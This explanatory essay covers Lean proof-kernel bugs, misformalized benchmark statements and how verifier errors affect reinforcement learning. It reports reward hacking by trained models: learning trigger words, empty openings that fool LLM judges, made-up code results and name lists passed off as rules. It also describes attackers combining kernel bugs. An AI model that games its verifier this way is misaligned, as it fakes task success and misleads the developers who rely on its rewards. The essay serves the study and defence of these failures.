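Suppose each of three kernels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular wrong proof. If their errors were unrelated, the chance that all three accepted it would be one in a billion. The real risk may also be tiny for a proof with an accidental mistake, but it is higher than this calculation suggests.

Many kernels share code, so five kernels that accept a proof may amount to only two or three separate checks. Lean4lean derives directly from the official C++ kernel, and the Arena describes it as "not really an independent implementation". It had the same bug as the official kernel in the Collatz case because its code for inductive types was translated from that kernel. Sonanoda and nanobruijn are modified versions of nanoda, and Claude wrote all of nanobruijn's modifications. Another kernel, kiota, is described as not being a fork.

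Kernels written from scratch can still share mistakes because, as Breitner has pointed out, their developers have little besides the official kernel's behavior to use as a specification. Nanoda accepted the false proof based on #14807 even though it is an independent implementation.

Lean's developers believe lean4lean did not have that bug, even though it shares much more with the official kernel than nanoda does. The reverse was true in the Collatz case, where lean4lean had the official kernel's bug and nanoda did not. It is therefore hard to predict which second kernel will catch the next bug.

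The calculation also assumes that the proof's author is not trying to exploit the kernels. An attacker can use a different bug in each kernel, rather than one they all share, if a single proof can trigger them all. Adding a kernel multiplies the chance of an accidental failure in all of them by a small number, but it only adds the work of finding one more bug to the attacker's total. If each bug took a week to find, an attacker could find one in each of three kernels in three weeks.

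Combining bugs is not always possible, because each kernel has to accept the entire proof. The combination worked in the Collatz disproof because the official kernel ignored part of a definition, which left room for a term designed for nanoda. Most bugs may not leave such a gap. The bugs also have to exist at the same time, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

Lean's developers therefore advise anyone who checks untrusted proofs to keep every kernel up to date. A reader on Hacker News pointed out that automatic updates carry a risk, because an attacker, possibly an AI model, could try to tamper with the checker's distribution instead of looking for a bug.

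Checking a proof with several kernels takes too little computing time to justify relying on one. In the Arena, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, nanoda takes 16 minutes, and the fastest checker takes about one minute. The best combination for an untrusted proof includes kernels with separate origins and at least one verified kernel. Anyone who keeps the exported proof can also recheck it with corrected kernels after someone finds the next bug.

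## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A bug-free kernel can still certify the wrong theorem. Mathematicians pose problems in ordinary language, and someone has to translate a problem into Lean before anyone can prove it there. A translation, or formalization, that differs in meaning from the original is a misformalization. Language models now do much of the translating, which is called autoformalization. A reader who had asked better-informed people commented on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that a wrongly coded problem statement is a more likely flaw in a Lean proof than a bug in Lean.

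### Why the kernel cannot detect it

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it does not receive the original sentence. Supplying the sentence would not help, because a program can prove that two statements agree only if both are precise. A precise version of the sentence would be another formalization, which could also be wrong.

Lean's kernel catches the mistakes an AI model makes when translating a proof, but not those it makes when translating the statement to be proved. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warn that a green check mark "can still certify the wrong theorem".

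FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems in Lean, has an example. The problem concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d for all the divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The sequence begins 2, 2, 6, 12, and the task is to prove that n always divides aₙ. Here is the Lean version, with a proof that has nothing to do with divisibility:

```
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
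    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  have h := ha 0
  simp at h
```

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that this version allows n to be 0. Mathlib treats 0 as having no divisors, so for n = 0 the left side of the hypothesis `ha` is an empty sum, which is 0, while the right side is 2⁰ = 1. No sequence can satisfy the hypothesis, so the theorem is vacuously true. The proof derives the contradiction 0 = 1 from `ha`, and the kernel is right to accept it because anything follows from a contradiction. Requiring n to be positive in both the hypothesis and the conclusion would restore the intended problem.

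A second FormalMath problem compares two sets. M contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a, and N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also the number 1. The Lean version states that M is a proper subset of N:

```
theorem quantitative_reasoning_zh_blue_41 :
    {x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a ^ 2 + 1} ⊂
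    {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b ^ 2 - 4 * b + 5} := by
  sorry
```

This looks like a faithful copy, but subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 1 − 4 is 0. That changes the first three values of b² − 4b + 5:

| b | Ordinary value | Value in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

In Lean, N therefore contains neither 1 nor 2, while M still contains 2. N is a proper subset of M, and the statement is false, so no model can prove it. Using integers instead of natural numbers would fix the problem.

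Other conventions cause similar trouble. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the square root of a negative real number.

### How common misformalization is

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search for such patterns and ran them on five Lean benchmarks. Other groups have corrected or converted several of these benchmarks, so the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems in total. It produced 4,833 findings.

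Most of these findings are warnings. For example, 1,518 concern a division where the program could not show that the divisor is nonzero, and 796 concern subtraction of natural numbers. Many are harmless because another part of the statement rules out the bad case. A language model that reviewed the warnings for the ProverBench benchmark dismissed 35% of them.

The audit has mechanical proof of a defect for 398 findings. Half of these are claims that ProverBench declares as axioms, so a model can "prove" them by citing them. This makes the tasks too easy even if the claims are perfect translations. Another 79 are counterexamples, which show that a statement is false and the task impossible.

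These totals are not an error rate, because one problem can appear in several versions and trigger several warnings. FormalMath alone has 141 proven findings, or about 2.5 per 100 problems. The true share of misformalized problems is probably higher, because the programs can't detect when a statement leaves out part of the question. For example, one problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases where equality holds. Several Lean versions state only the inequality, which is a correct theorem, but proving it does not solve the whole problem.

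The original problem can also be wrong. One ProverBench problem gives a formula for all the whole-number solutions of an equation, but two variables in the formula are swapped, so a faithful translation would preserve the mistake.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how defects affect scores by correcting 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two models had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other two. Correcting statements that were too weak had the opposite effect on ProofNet, a benchmark of university-level problems, where the models scored lower on a corrected version than on the original. The two kinds of error can partly cancel each other out, so a benchmark's overall score may look plausible even if many of its problems are faulty.

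Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, measured the reliability of a system that formalizes answers automatically. A model answers a mathematics question eight times, and the system picks the most common answer. It then translates the claim that this answer is correct into Lean and tries to prove it. Of the answers the system accepted, 84.5% were correct, and it accepted 88.0% of the correct answers. An LLM judge accepted more of the correct answers (96.1%), but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct.

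The other 15.5% of the accepted answers did not match the reference answers. A sound kernel does not accept proofs of false statements, so if the reference answer is right, a proof of a wrong answer must be a proof of some other claim. For example, if a question asks for the smallest number with a certain property and the formal statement leaves out "smallest", any number with the property would pass. Chen and colleagues also attribute the errors to the steps before the proof, such as the translation. Their 84.5% depends on how often the model's most common answer was already right, so it would be lower on harder questions even if the translations were just as good.

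### Erdős problems with unintended answers

The clearest public cases involve Paul Erdős's problems, many of which Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project has stated in Lean. A model given one of these statements can look for the easiest proof of the statement exactly as written.

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Problem 124 on its own. In the Lean forum discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the formal statement before everyone got excited. He hadn't read it carefully, but he suspected a problem with DeepMind's version.

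The statement was weaker than the problem Erdős intended. It followed from Brown's criterion, a known result about which numbers are sums of distinct terms of a sequence. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalization, but the error began with Erdős, who posed the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them. A formalization can match a published statement and still differ from what the author meant.

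Problem 480 is a simpler case. It asks whether, for every infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many pairs m and n such that

|x₍ₘ₊ₙ₎ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 · n)

The formal statement should have required n to be nonzero, but it required this of m instead. When n = 0, the left side is xₘ − xₘ, which is 0, and the right side is a division by zero, which Lean also evaluates as 0. The inequality therefore holds for every m. Aristotle found this trivial proof. The mathematician John Baez later distinguished it from Harmonic's real solutions when he corrected a post about AI and the Erdős problems.

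Such proofs are useful for finding errors. AI systems also revealed a missing hypothesis in the formal version of Problem 56. But this way of finding errors works only when the error makes the statement easy to prove or disprove. A long, difficult proof of a slightly weaker theorem would raise less suspicion.

Some people have started writing the formal statement themselves. For Problem 367, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to formalize a proof but wrote the final statement by hand to guard against AI exploits, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. The whole process took two to three hours.

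A theorem can also match its own description but fall short of the famous problem that people associate with it. In October 2026, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a framework in particle physics. Proving this is part of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI at first withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. After the committee released the Lean code, the mathematician Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it proves only "weak existence", which the official problem description excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. Woit does not claim that the code contains a logical error, so recompiling it would not answer him. Checking his objection requires comparing the Lean theorem with the official description.

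### Ways to check a statement

One check that takes little effort is to try to disprove the statement. For the two sets in FormalMath, it is enough to notice that 2 belongs to M but not to Lean's version of N. The proof assistant Isabelle has long had tools that search for counterexamples automatically, but Lean's richer type system makes this harder. A successful disproof shows that something is wrong, but the error may be in the original claim rather than in its formalization. If the claim is an open conjecture, the disproof might even be a discovery.

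Vacuous theorems pass this check because they are true. A program can look for them by trying to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. This immediately exposes the faulty divisor problem. But neither check detects that half of the triangle problem is missing, because the inequality is true and triangles exist.

People can also test a statement on cases they already understand. One problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, is to prove that 997 points in the plane, taken in pairs, have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early Lean version did not require the points to be different. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint. Anyone who tried this case would have found the error. But testers have to think of the right case, and many definitions in advanced mathematics are hard to test by calculation.

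One can also check definitions by proving a theorem that should hold if they are right, instead of calculating examples. zkSecurity's *Lean4 formalization of "A Simplified Round-by-round Soundness Proof of FRI"* describes doing this for a cryptography paper, which shows that a verifier will rarely accept a dishonest prover. A verifier that rejected everyone would also satisfy that theorem, so the formalizer had AI tools prove that the verifier accepts honest provers. He also compared the Lean statements with the paper by eye and noticed that the Lean version had an extra condition, which he thought made no practical difference. He said he would need to work through examples to be completely sure.

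Another approach is to translate the formal statement back into words. A model describes the Lean code without access to the original problem, and a person or another model compares the description with the original. This should reveal that the triangle problem has lost its second question, but it could easily miss the subtraction error. The natural description of the code is "b² − 4b + 5 for a positive whole number b", which matches the original exactly. The description would have to mention that Lean's subtraction is unusual here.

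Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested a more direct method, in which a language model reads the original problem and the Lean version together. They asked it about six types of error in each of 92 problems, for 552 judgments in total. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. That works out to roughly 320 alarms for about 85 real errors. Reviewers could still save time by skipping the cases without an alarm, though they would miss some errors. The model was best at spotting wrong definitions and missing conditions. It was worst at noticing errors in the original problem, and only slightly better at recognizing that a translation had changed the meaning of a claim.

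Two people can formalize the same problem separately and then prove their versions equivalent. This works well for definitions. ProofNet originally defined a "perfect set" as a closed set that equals its set of cluster points, while a later version uses Mathlib's own definition. A proof that the same sets satisfy both definitions would show that they agree, but it would not reveal a misunderstanding shared by both authors.

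Equivalence is much less informative for complete theorems. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so once we have proved both, proving them equivalent is trivial. In this sense, Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. An equivalence proof is informative only if it connects the two statements without first proving each one.

Expert review can catch all these kinds of error, but experts still miss some. Researchers carefully reviewed miniF2F, a popular set of 488 competition problems, and released a corrected version in 2025. The automatic audit still found eight proven defects in each of the corrected version's two parts. Reviewers can also report errors that aren't there. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize a Lean version of a linear algebra exercise for omitting the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which they say the theorem needs. But the axiom of choice,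 which Lean includes, guarantees the required subspace in infinite dimensions too, so the Lean statement is true and more general than the exercise.

Using Mathlib's well-tested definitions, as Alpöge did for the Riemann hypothesis, leaves less to review. But a correct definition can still follow an unexpected convention in a special case. The divisor problem became vacuous because of how Mathlib defines the divisors of 0. A CombiBench problem about repeating sequences had a similar flaw. It required that no number smaller than N be a period, but Mathlib counts 0 as a period of every sequence, so the requirement was impossible to meet.

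Mathlib also lacks many definitions that open problems need. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) called for official statement files for open problems but warned that these files could contain misformalizations too. Joseph Myers replied that Formal Conjectures had over 4,000 lines of supporting material not in Mathlib. He thought some of its definitions needed more supporting theorems to show that they were correct and usable. Google DeepMind was paying another participant, Yaël Dillies, to develop such theorems for some difficult definitions, including that of planar graphs.

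### Sixteen million lines of definitions and theorems

In the same discussion, Timothy Chow pointed out that an ordinary lemma in a new paper is much harder to check than a famous conjecture. Experts have an incentive to examine one formal version of the Riemann hypothesis closely, and thousands of people can then rely on their work. Few people will do the same for a lemma that only a handful of specialists need.

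This problem is especially large for the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields that Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. In November 2026, the startup Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had formalized the whole project. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents turned about 7,654 pages into roughly 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 lines per page.

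The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as long, but its readers care mainly about a few final theorems. If those statements are right, an odd definition deep inside the proof does no harm. Readers of a reference work, however, may want to use any of its definitions or theorems. Even if only one page in three introduced a new definition, there would be more than 2,500 to review. At half an hour each, that would take over 1,250 hours, and reviewers would still have to compare the theorems with the original text.

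A mistake in a definition can show up when later theorems depend on it. Suppose an agent defined a type of geometric object so narrowly that nothing satisfied the definition. Theorems about all such objects would be vacuously true and easy to prove. But a later theorem that constructs one would be impossible to prove, and that failure would point to the mistake. The agent could then correct the definition or weaken the later theorem, and only a comparison with the original would show which it had done.

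Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, told TechCrunch that the company wanted the definitions "to not fight with each other". Such a library needs compatible definitions, but compatible definitions can still describe objects slightly different from those in the Stacks Project. Mehta reports that one of Axiom's Lean experts first taught the agents a sense of mathematical taste, and that the agents later found many of their tasks themselves. Good taste may make the library easier to use, but it does not ensure that each definition matches the book.

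In Tau Ceti, another AI-built library, people audit the roadmaps for what the library should contain, and AI systems review each contribution using a rubric that people write. This lets a small group guide a large library. But the reviewing models may miss the same kinds of errors as the models that wrote the code, so a subtly wrong definition could pass review.

UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that Axiom wants its agents to reuse the Stacks results in new proofs. Someone who uses one of these results may never read the definitions behind it. If a new theorem's statement depends on a wrong definition, the statement will have the same error, and the kernel will still accept its proof.

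## What verifier errors do in reinforcement learning

A misformalized problem in a benchmark distorts a score. In training, a wrong verdict from the verifier also changes the model that produces the next outputs, so an error that starts out rare can become common. Most errors only slow training down. The most dangerous are false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

### The group-relative advantage

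Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, or with a close variant. GRPO compares each output's reward r, which is 1 or 0, with the rewards of the other outputs for the same problem. The resulting score is the output's advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If the verifier gave every output the same extra reward, the advantages would not change.

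### How random errors shrink the signal

Suppose the verifier accepts each wrong output with probability f and rejects each correct one with probability n, regardless of what the output looks like. A correct output then earns 1 − n on average, and a wrong one earns f. The difference between them is

J = 1 − f − n

Statisticians call this number Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones.

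If a share p of the outputs is correct, the average reward is q = f + Jp. Subtracting this average gives

- for a correct output: (1 − n) − q = J(1 − p)
- for a wrong output: f − q = −Jp

With a perfect verifier, these values would be 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply both by J. If J is positive, training still favors correct outputs, but less strongly.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is √(q(1 − q)) in a large group. The average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong outputs is therefore

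J / √(q(1 − q))

Since q depends on f as well as J, two verifiers with the same J can produce different gaps. For example, a strict verifier that accepts 5% of wrong outputs and rejects 35% of correct ones has J = 0.6, as does a lenient verifier that accepts 35% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of correct ones.

| Share of outputs that are correct | Gap with a perfect verifier | Gap with the strict verifier | Gap with the lenient verifier |
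|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.92 | 1.22 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.22 | 1.92 |

The strict verifier is better for hard problems and the lenient one for easy problems. When 10% of outputs are correct, the lenient verifier accepts 41% of all outputs, and fewer than a quarter of those are correct. The strict verifier accepts 11%, and 59% of those are correct.

Small groups reduce the strict verifier's advantage over the lenient one. With eight outputs per group and 10% of outputs correct, the gaps are 1.38 for the strict verifier and 1.13 for the lenient one. The strict verifier rejects all eight outputs in 39% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

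### Experiments with random errors

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested how much J matters by training the small model Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They checked the programs with tests and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems. The table shows the average of five runs for each setting.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
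|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when J was slightly negative. At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. This fits the formula for the gap, because most of the model's programs were wrong throughout training. The theory predicts that false negatives do more harm late in training, when nearly all outputs are correct, but these runs ended long before that point.

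Rad and colleagues also derive a stronger claim, which they call "rate, not fate". In their idealized model, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier, and errors only slow training. Their runs of 1,410 steps were too short to confirm this. The claim also assumes that nothing limits how far the policy moves from the original model. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far, and with that penalty a lower J leads to a lower final accuracy even in theory.

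A different experiment suggests that random errors do little harm at moderate rates. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for a random share of the questions. They used PPO, an older algorithm in which a second network estimates the expected reward. With 40% of the questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. Training failed when 50% of the questions were flipped.

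Flipping the rewards on 40% of questions gives J = 0.2 on average, so theory predicts that the model will still learn. But on each flipped question, every wrong output earned a reward and every correct one earned nothing. The model must have generalized from the other 60% of questions.

Lv and colleagues think that much of the improvement came from reasoning habits the model already had. To test this, they ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using 40 common reasoning phrases, such as "first, I need to". Accuracy reached 70.21%, then fell because the model kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space. A model with weaker reasoning skills tolerated much less noise. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped to zero when the rewards were flipped for 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4.

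Qwen models may also have memorized the test. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In another study they describe, random rewards, which have J = 0 and so should have produced no improvement, raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1.

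*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated such an experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems, which the Qwen model could not have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards led to small, unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped on MATH-500. One explanation is memorization, and another is that limiting the size of each update strengthens habits the model already has.

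Studies also disagree about whether errors do more harm when they affect single outputs or whole groups. Lv and colleagues flipped the results for whole questions because they expected flips of single outputs to have little effect. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Gupta and Joshi tested several error patterns in programming, including flips of single outputs and of a whole group's test results. Flipping up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the error-free run, whereas flipping 10% of single outputs lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Despite the paper's title, a real verifier based on a model with 4 billion parameters did much worse than one with 30 billion, with a best reward of 0.704 compared with 0.871.

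### False positives that a policy can learn to trigger

The chance of a random error depends only on whether the output is correct. The chance of a systematic error also depends on some other feature of the question or the output, such as its format or wording. For example, a verifier might accept any output that contains a certain word. If 5% of wrong outputs contain the word at first, the false-positive rate is 5%, and J is 0.95 if there are no false negatives. But the verifier rewards every output with the word, so training makes the word more common. Once every output contains it, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is zero.

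Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), using arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models with a variant of GRPO for 500 steps and added one kind of error to a perfect verifier, so they could track both the reward and the true accuracy. The table shows accuracy on new problems after training.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
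|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects outputs that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with a certain word related to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

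The random errors did limited damage. Neither type was consistently worse, since Qwen3 lost more from false positives and OLMo3 lost more from false negatives. The systematic false negatives did little harm because the models could learn to avoid the formatting mark.

Models can get around a verifier that rejects nearly everything. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every output in English, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo3 stayed in English but repeated words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its output. Models can do this only if the verifier accepts some version of a correct answer. If it rejected every answer to a class of questions, training could not improve the model on them.

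The systematic false positives did far more harm. When the verifier accepted answers within 10% of the right one, nearly all outputs received a reward by about step 50. Their advantages were then zero, and accuracy stopped improving.

The two trigger words had such different effects because they came with different behavior. The model put the polite word at the start of an otherwise normal solution, so it could still calculate correctly. With the programming word, the model began to write code, which it could not run, and made up the result. It received full reward while it lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

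To measure this difference, the team defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to outputs containing the trigger. A negative value means that these outputs tend to be worse than others for the same question. The team then ran the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers. A phrase with a conditional advantage of −0.13 that appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's outputs reduced accuracy to 2%. Another phrase had a similar value of −0.14 but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs, and it left accuracy at 89%. The second phrase was rare enough that the model learned to answer correctly before it learned to rely on the phrase.

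The initial error rate was therefore a poor guide to the final result. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer, instead of both, lowered the initial false-positive rate but led to worse training, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The reliability of the trigger also matters. When the programming word earned a reward only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally.

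These results held with a 32-billion-parameter model and across three random seeds, but all come from one arithmetic task with errors that the researchers designed. The results help explain why the weak Python tests in Zhang's experiment did so little damage, since the model never learned to write more of the incorrect programs that passed those tests.

### A judge that accepted empty answers

Researchers at Tencent AI Lab and three universities found an exploitable false positive by accident while training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). The judge was given the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and checked whether the response matched the reference. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only a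 generic opening of the kind that comes before a solution, which the judge kept accepting. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the outputs ended up as the same short phrase.

The team then tested a range of judges with ten empty responses, such as generic openings and single punctuation marks. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B accepted some of the openings as correct 60% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o accepted a punctuation mark up to 35% of the time on some tests. The judges made these errors even though they were given the right answer. Larger models were often more vulnerable, and asking for step-by-step reasoning or taking a majority vote did not reliably help.

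An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal this weakness, because models rarely answer a question with just a colon. But a policy in training produces huge numbers of outputs, some of which break off early, and one lucky reward can be enough to start the process.

### Lists in place of rules

A verifier can work as designed and still reward the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier checked only whether the answer gave the right direction for each train in the example, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding a rule.

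To catch this, the team renamed all the trains and cars and ran the same answer again. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Olmo 3 sometimes submitted such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Mistral's Ministral never did. Across all models, the team found 40 of these shortcuts in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5-mini used none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

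Helff and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to RLVR, but the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The team got better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of the same model, one with the original verifier and one with the renaming test. The first copy increasingly earned rewards for answers that failed the renaming test, while the second did not.

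Some of the lists were written as rules whose conditions named particular cars. The team suggests that training may encourage models to hide their shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the task required a rule and the model found the easiest answer in that format.

### Correcting the rewards

If errors are random and their rates are known, one can adjust the rewards to compensate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways of doing this. Their backward correction replaces each reward r with

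(r − f) / J

For the strict verifier above, an accepted output then counts as 1.58 and a rejected one as −0.08. Correct outputs receive an average reward of exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But the corrected rewards vary more as J shrinks, which makes training less stable. Developers have to apply the correction after GRPO computes its advantages, because GRPO would otherwise cancel it by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation.

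The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate n. It gives each accepted output a weight of n and each rejected one a weight of n − 1, so that the average update points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier. Correct outputs then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones an average weight of −J, so training pushes the policy away from wrong outputs.

Cai and colleagues estimate n during training by having a small language model recheck some rejected outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that this requires rechecking about 10% of the rejections. The forward correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false negatives were artificial and depended on the answer's format. The corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

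These methods have not been tested against false positives that a policy can exploit, and there is reason to doubt that they would work. The formulas assume that an output's chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. In one case that broke this assumption, researchers used a model's own wrong answers as the answer key, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

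### Adding or replacing a verifier

A second verifier that rechecks rejected answers can recover false negatives, as TinyV and the hybrid checker of Huang and colleagues did. It does not catch wrong answers that the first verifier accepts, and it can add false positives.

Making the judge more robust is a more direct defense against exploitation. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled them as wrong. They trained new judges on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judges almost never accepted the ten empty responses, and they agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. But the team tested them only on fixed responses, not against a policy in training, which might find other ways to fool them.

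Another team ran that test, according to Gupta and Joshi. It trained a judge to reject the tokens it had wrongly accepted, which prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But when the team searched for new tokens, it found some that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

Developers can also use an expensive but reliable verifier for only some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier in one step out of ten overcame most of the harm from near misses and the polite word. With the programming word, accuracy still collapsed unless they used the perfect verifier in every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then rewarded every output equally, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

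### Testing a verifier before training

Some exploitable errors are easy to find before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses fuzzing, the technique that exposed flaws in lean-zip, to generate answers that might fool a verifier. Each answer goes to the verifier under test and to a stricter one. If only the stricter one rejects an answer, a developer should examine that answer more closely.

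Ray built three verifiers with deliberate but realistic bugs. They accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong commands to other software, and 56% of the wrong programs. The stricter versions accepted none of them. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer was the most useful repair, lowering the false-positive rate from 83% to 23%. A check for contradictory answers made no further difference.

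Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right value appeared somewhere in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether these count as errors depends on what the task requires. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read fewer formats. A third tool, for software commands, rejected all 80 wrong cases only because it could not read any of them. A low false-positive rate is therefore little evidence that a checker works unless it is also tested on correct answers.

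In Ray's tests, a simple search usually found a wrong mathematical answer that the faulty verifier accepted within two attempts. But the search chose from a fixed list of templates, and Ray did not train a language model. The method can reveal a weakness in a verifier, but a policy may find one that nobody thought to test.

### Rewards from a kernel

A proof assistant's kernel comes closer to J = 1 than any other verifier in common use. It accepts an invalid proof only if it has a bug, and it rejects valid ones mainly when they exceed a limit on time or memory. Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, which it described in *Nature* in November 2025.

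AlphaProof works on one Lean statement at a time. A neural network suggests tactics, Lean applies them and returns what remains to be proved, and a search program selects which line of argument to continue. When nothing remains, the proof is complete and the network learns from it. Each tactic carries a small penalty, which encourages short proofs. The search may fail to find a proof of a true statement, but that is not a false negative by the kernel.

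This training requires far more formal statements than people have written. Google DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems written in ordinary language, often in several ways, into about 80 million formal statements. Many of these probably differ slightly in meaning from the original problems.

Most of these mistranslations do no harm when the goal is to teach a system to prove statements. If a translation leaves out half of a problem, the remaining half is still a theorem, and rewarding a proof of it is still right because training checks proofs against the formal statement. False statements can be useful too, since AlphaProof tries to disprove each statement as well as prove it. For example, the faulty FormalMath problem about two sets could teach it that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero.

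Attempting both proof and disproof also offers some protection against kernel bugs. A policy that found a way to prove `False` could earn a reward for any statement, which would be the worst kind of exploitable false positive. But it could then both prove and disprove the same statement, and developers could watch for such pairs. They could also recheck a sample of proofs with other kernels.

Bad translations can still make training less useful. If many statements had contradictory assumptions, for example, the system would learn to look for contradictions instead of learning mathematics. It also soon stops learning from statements that are too easy, and uses up computing time on those that are too hard.

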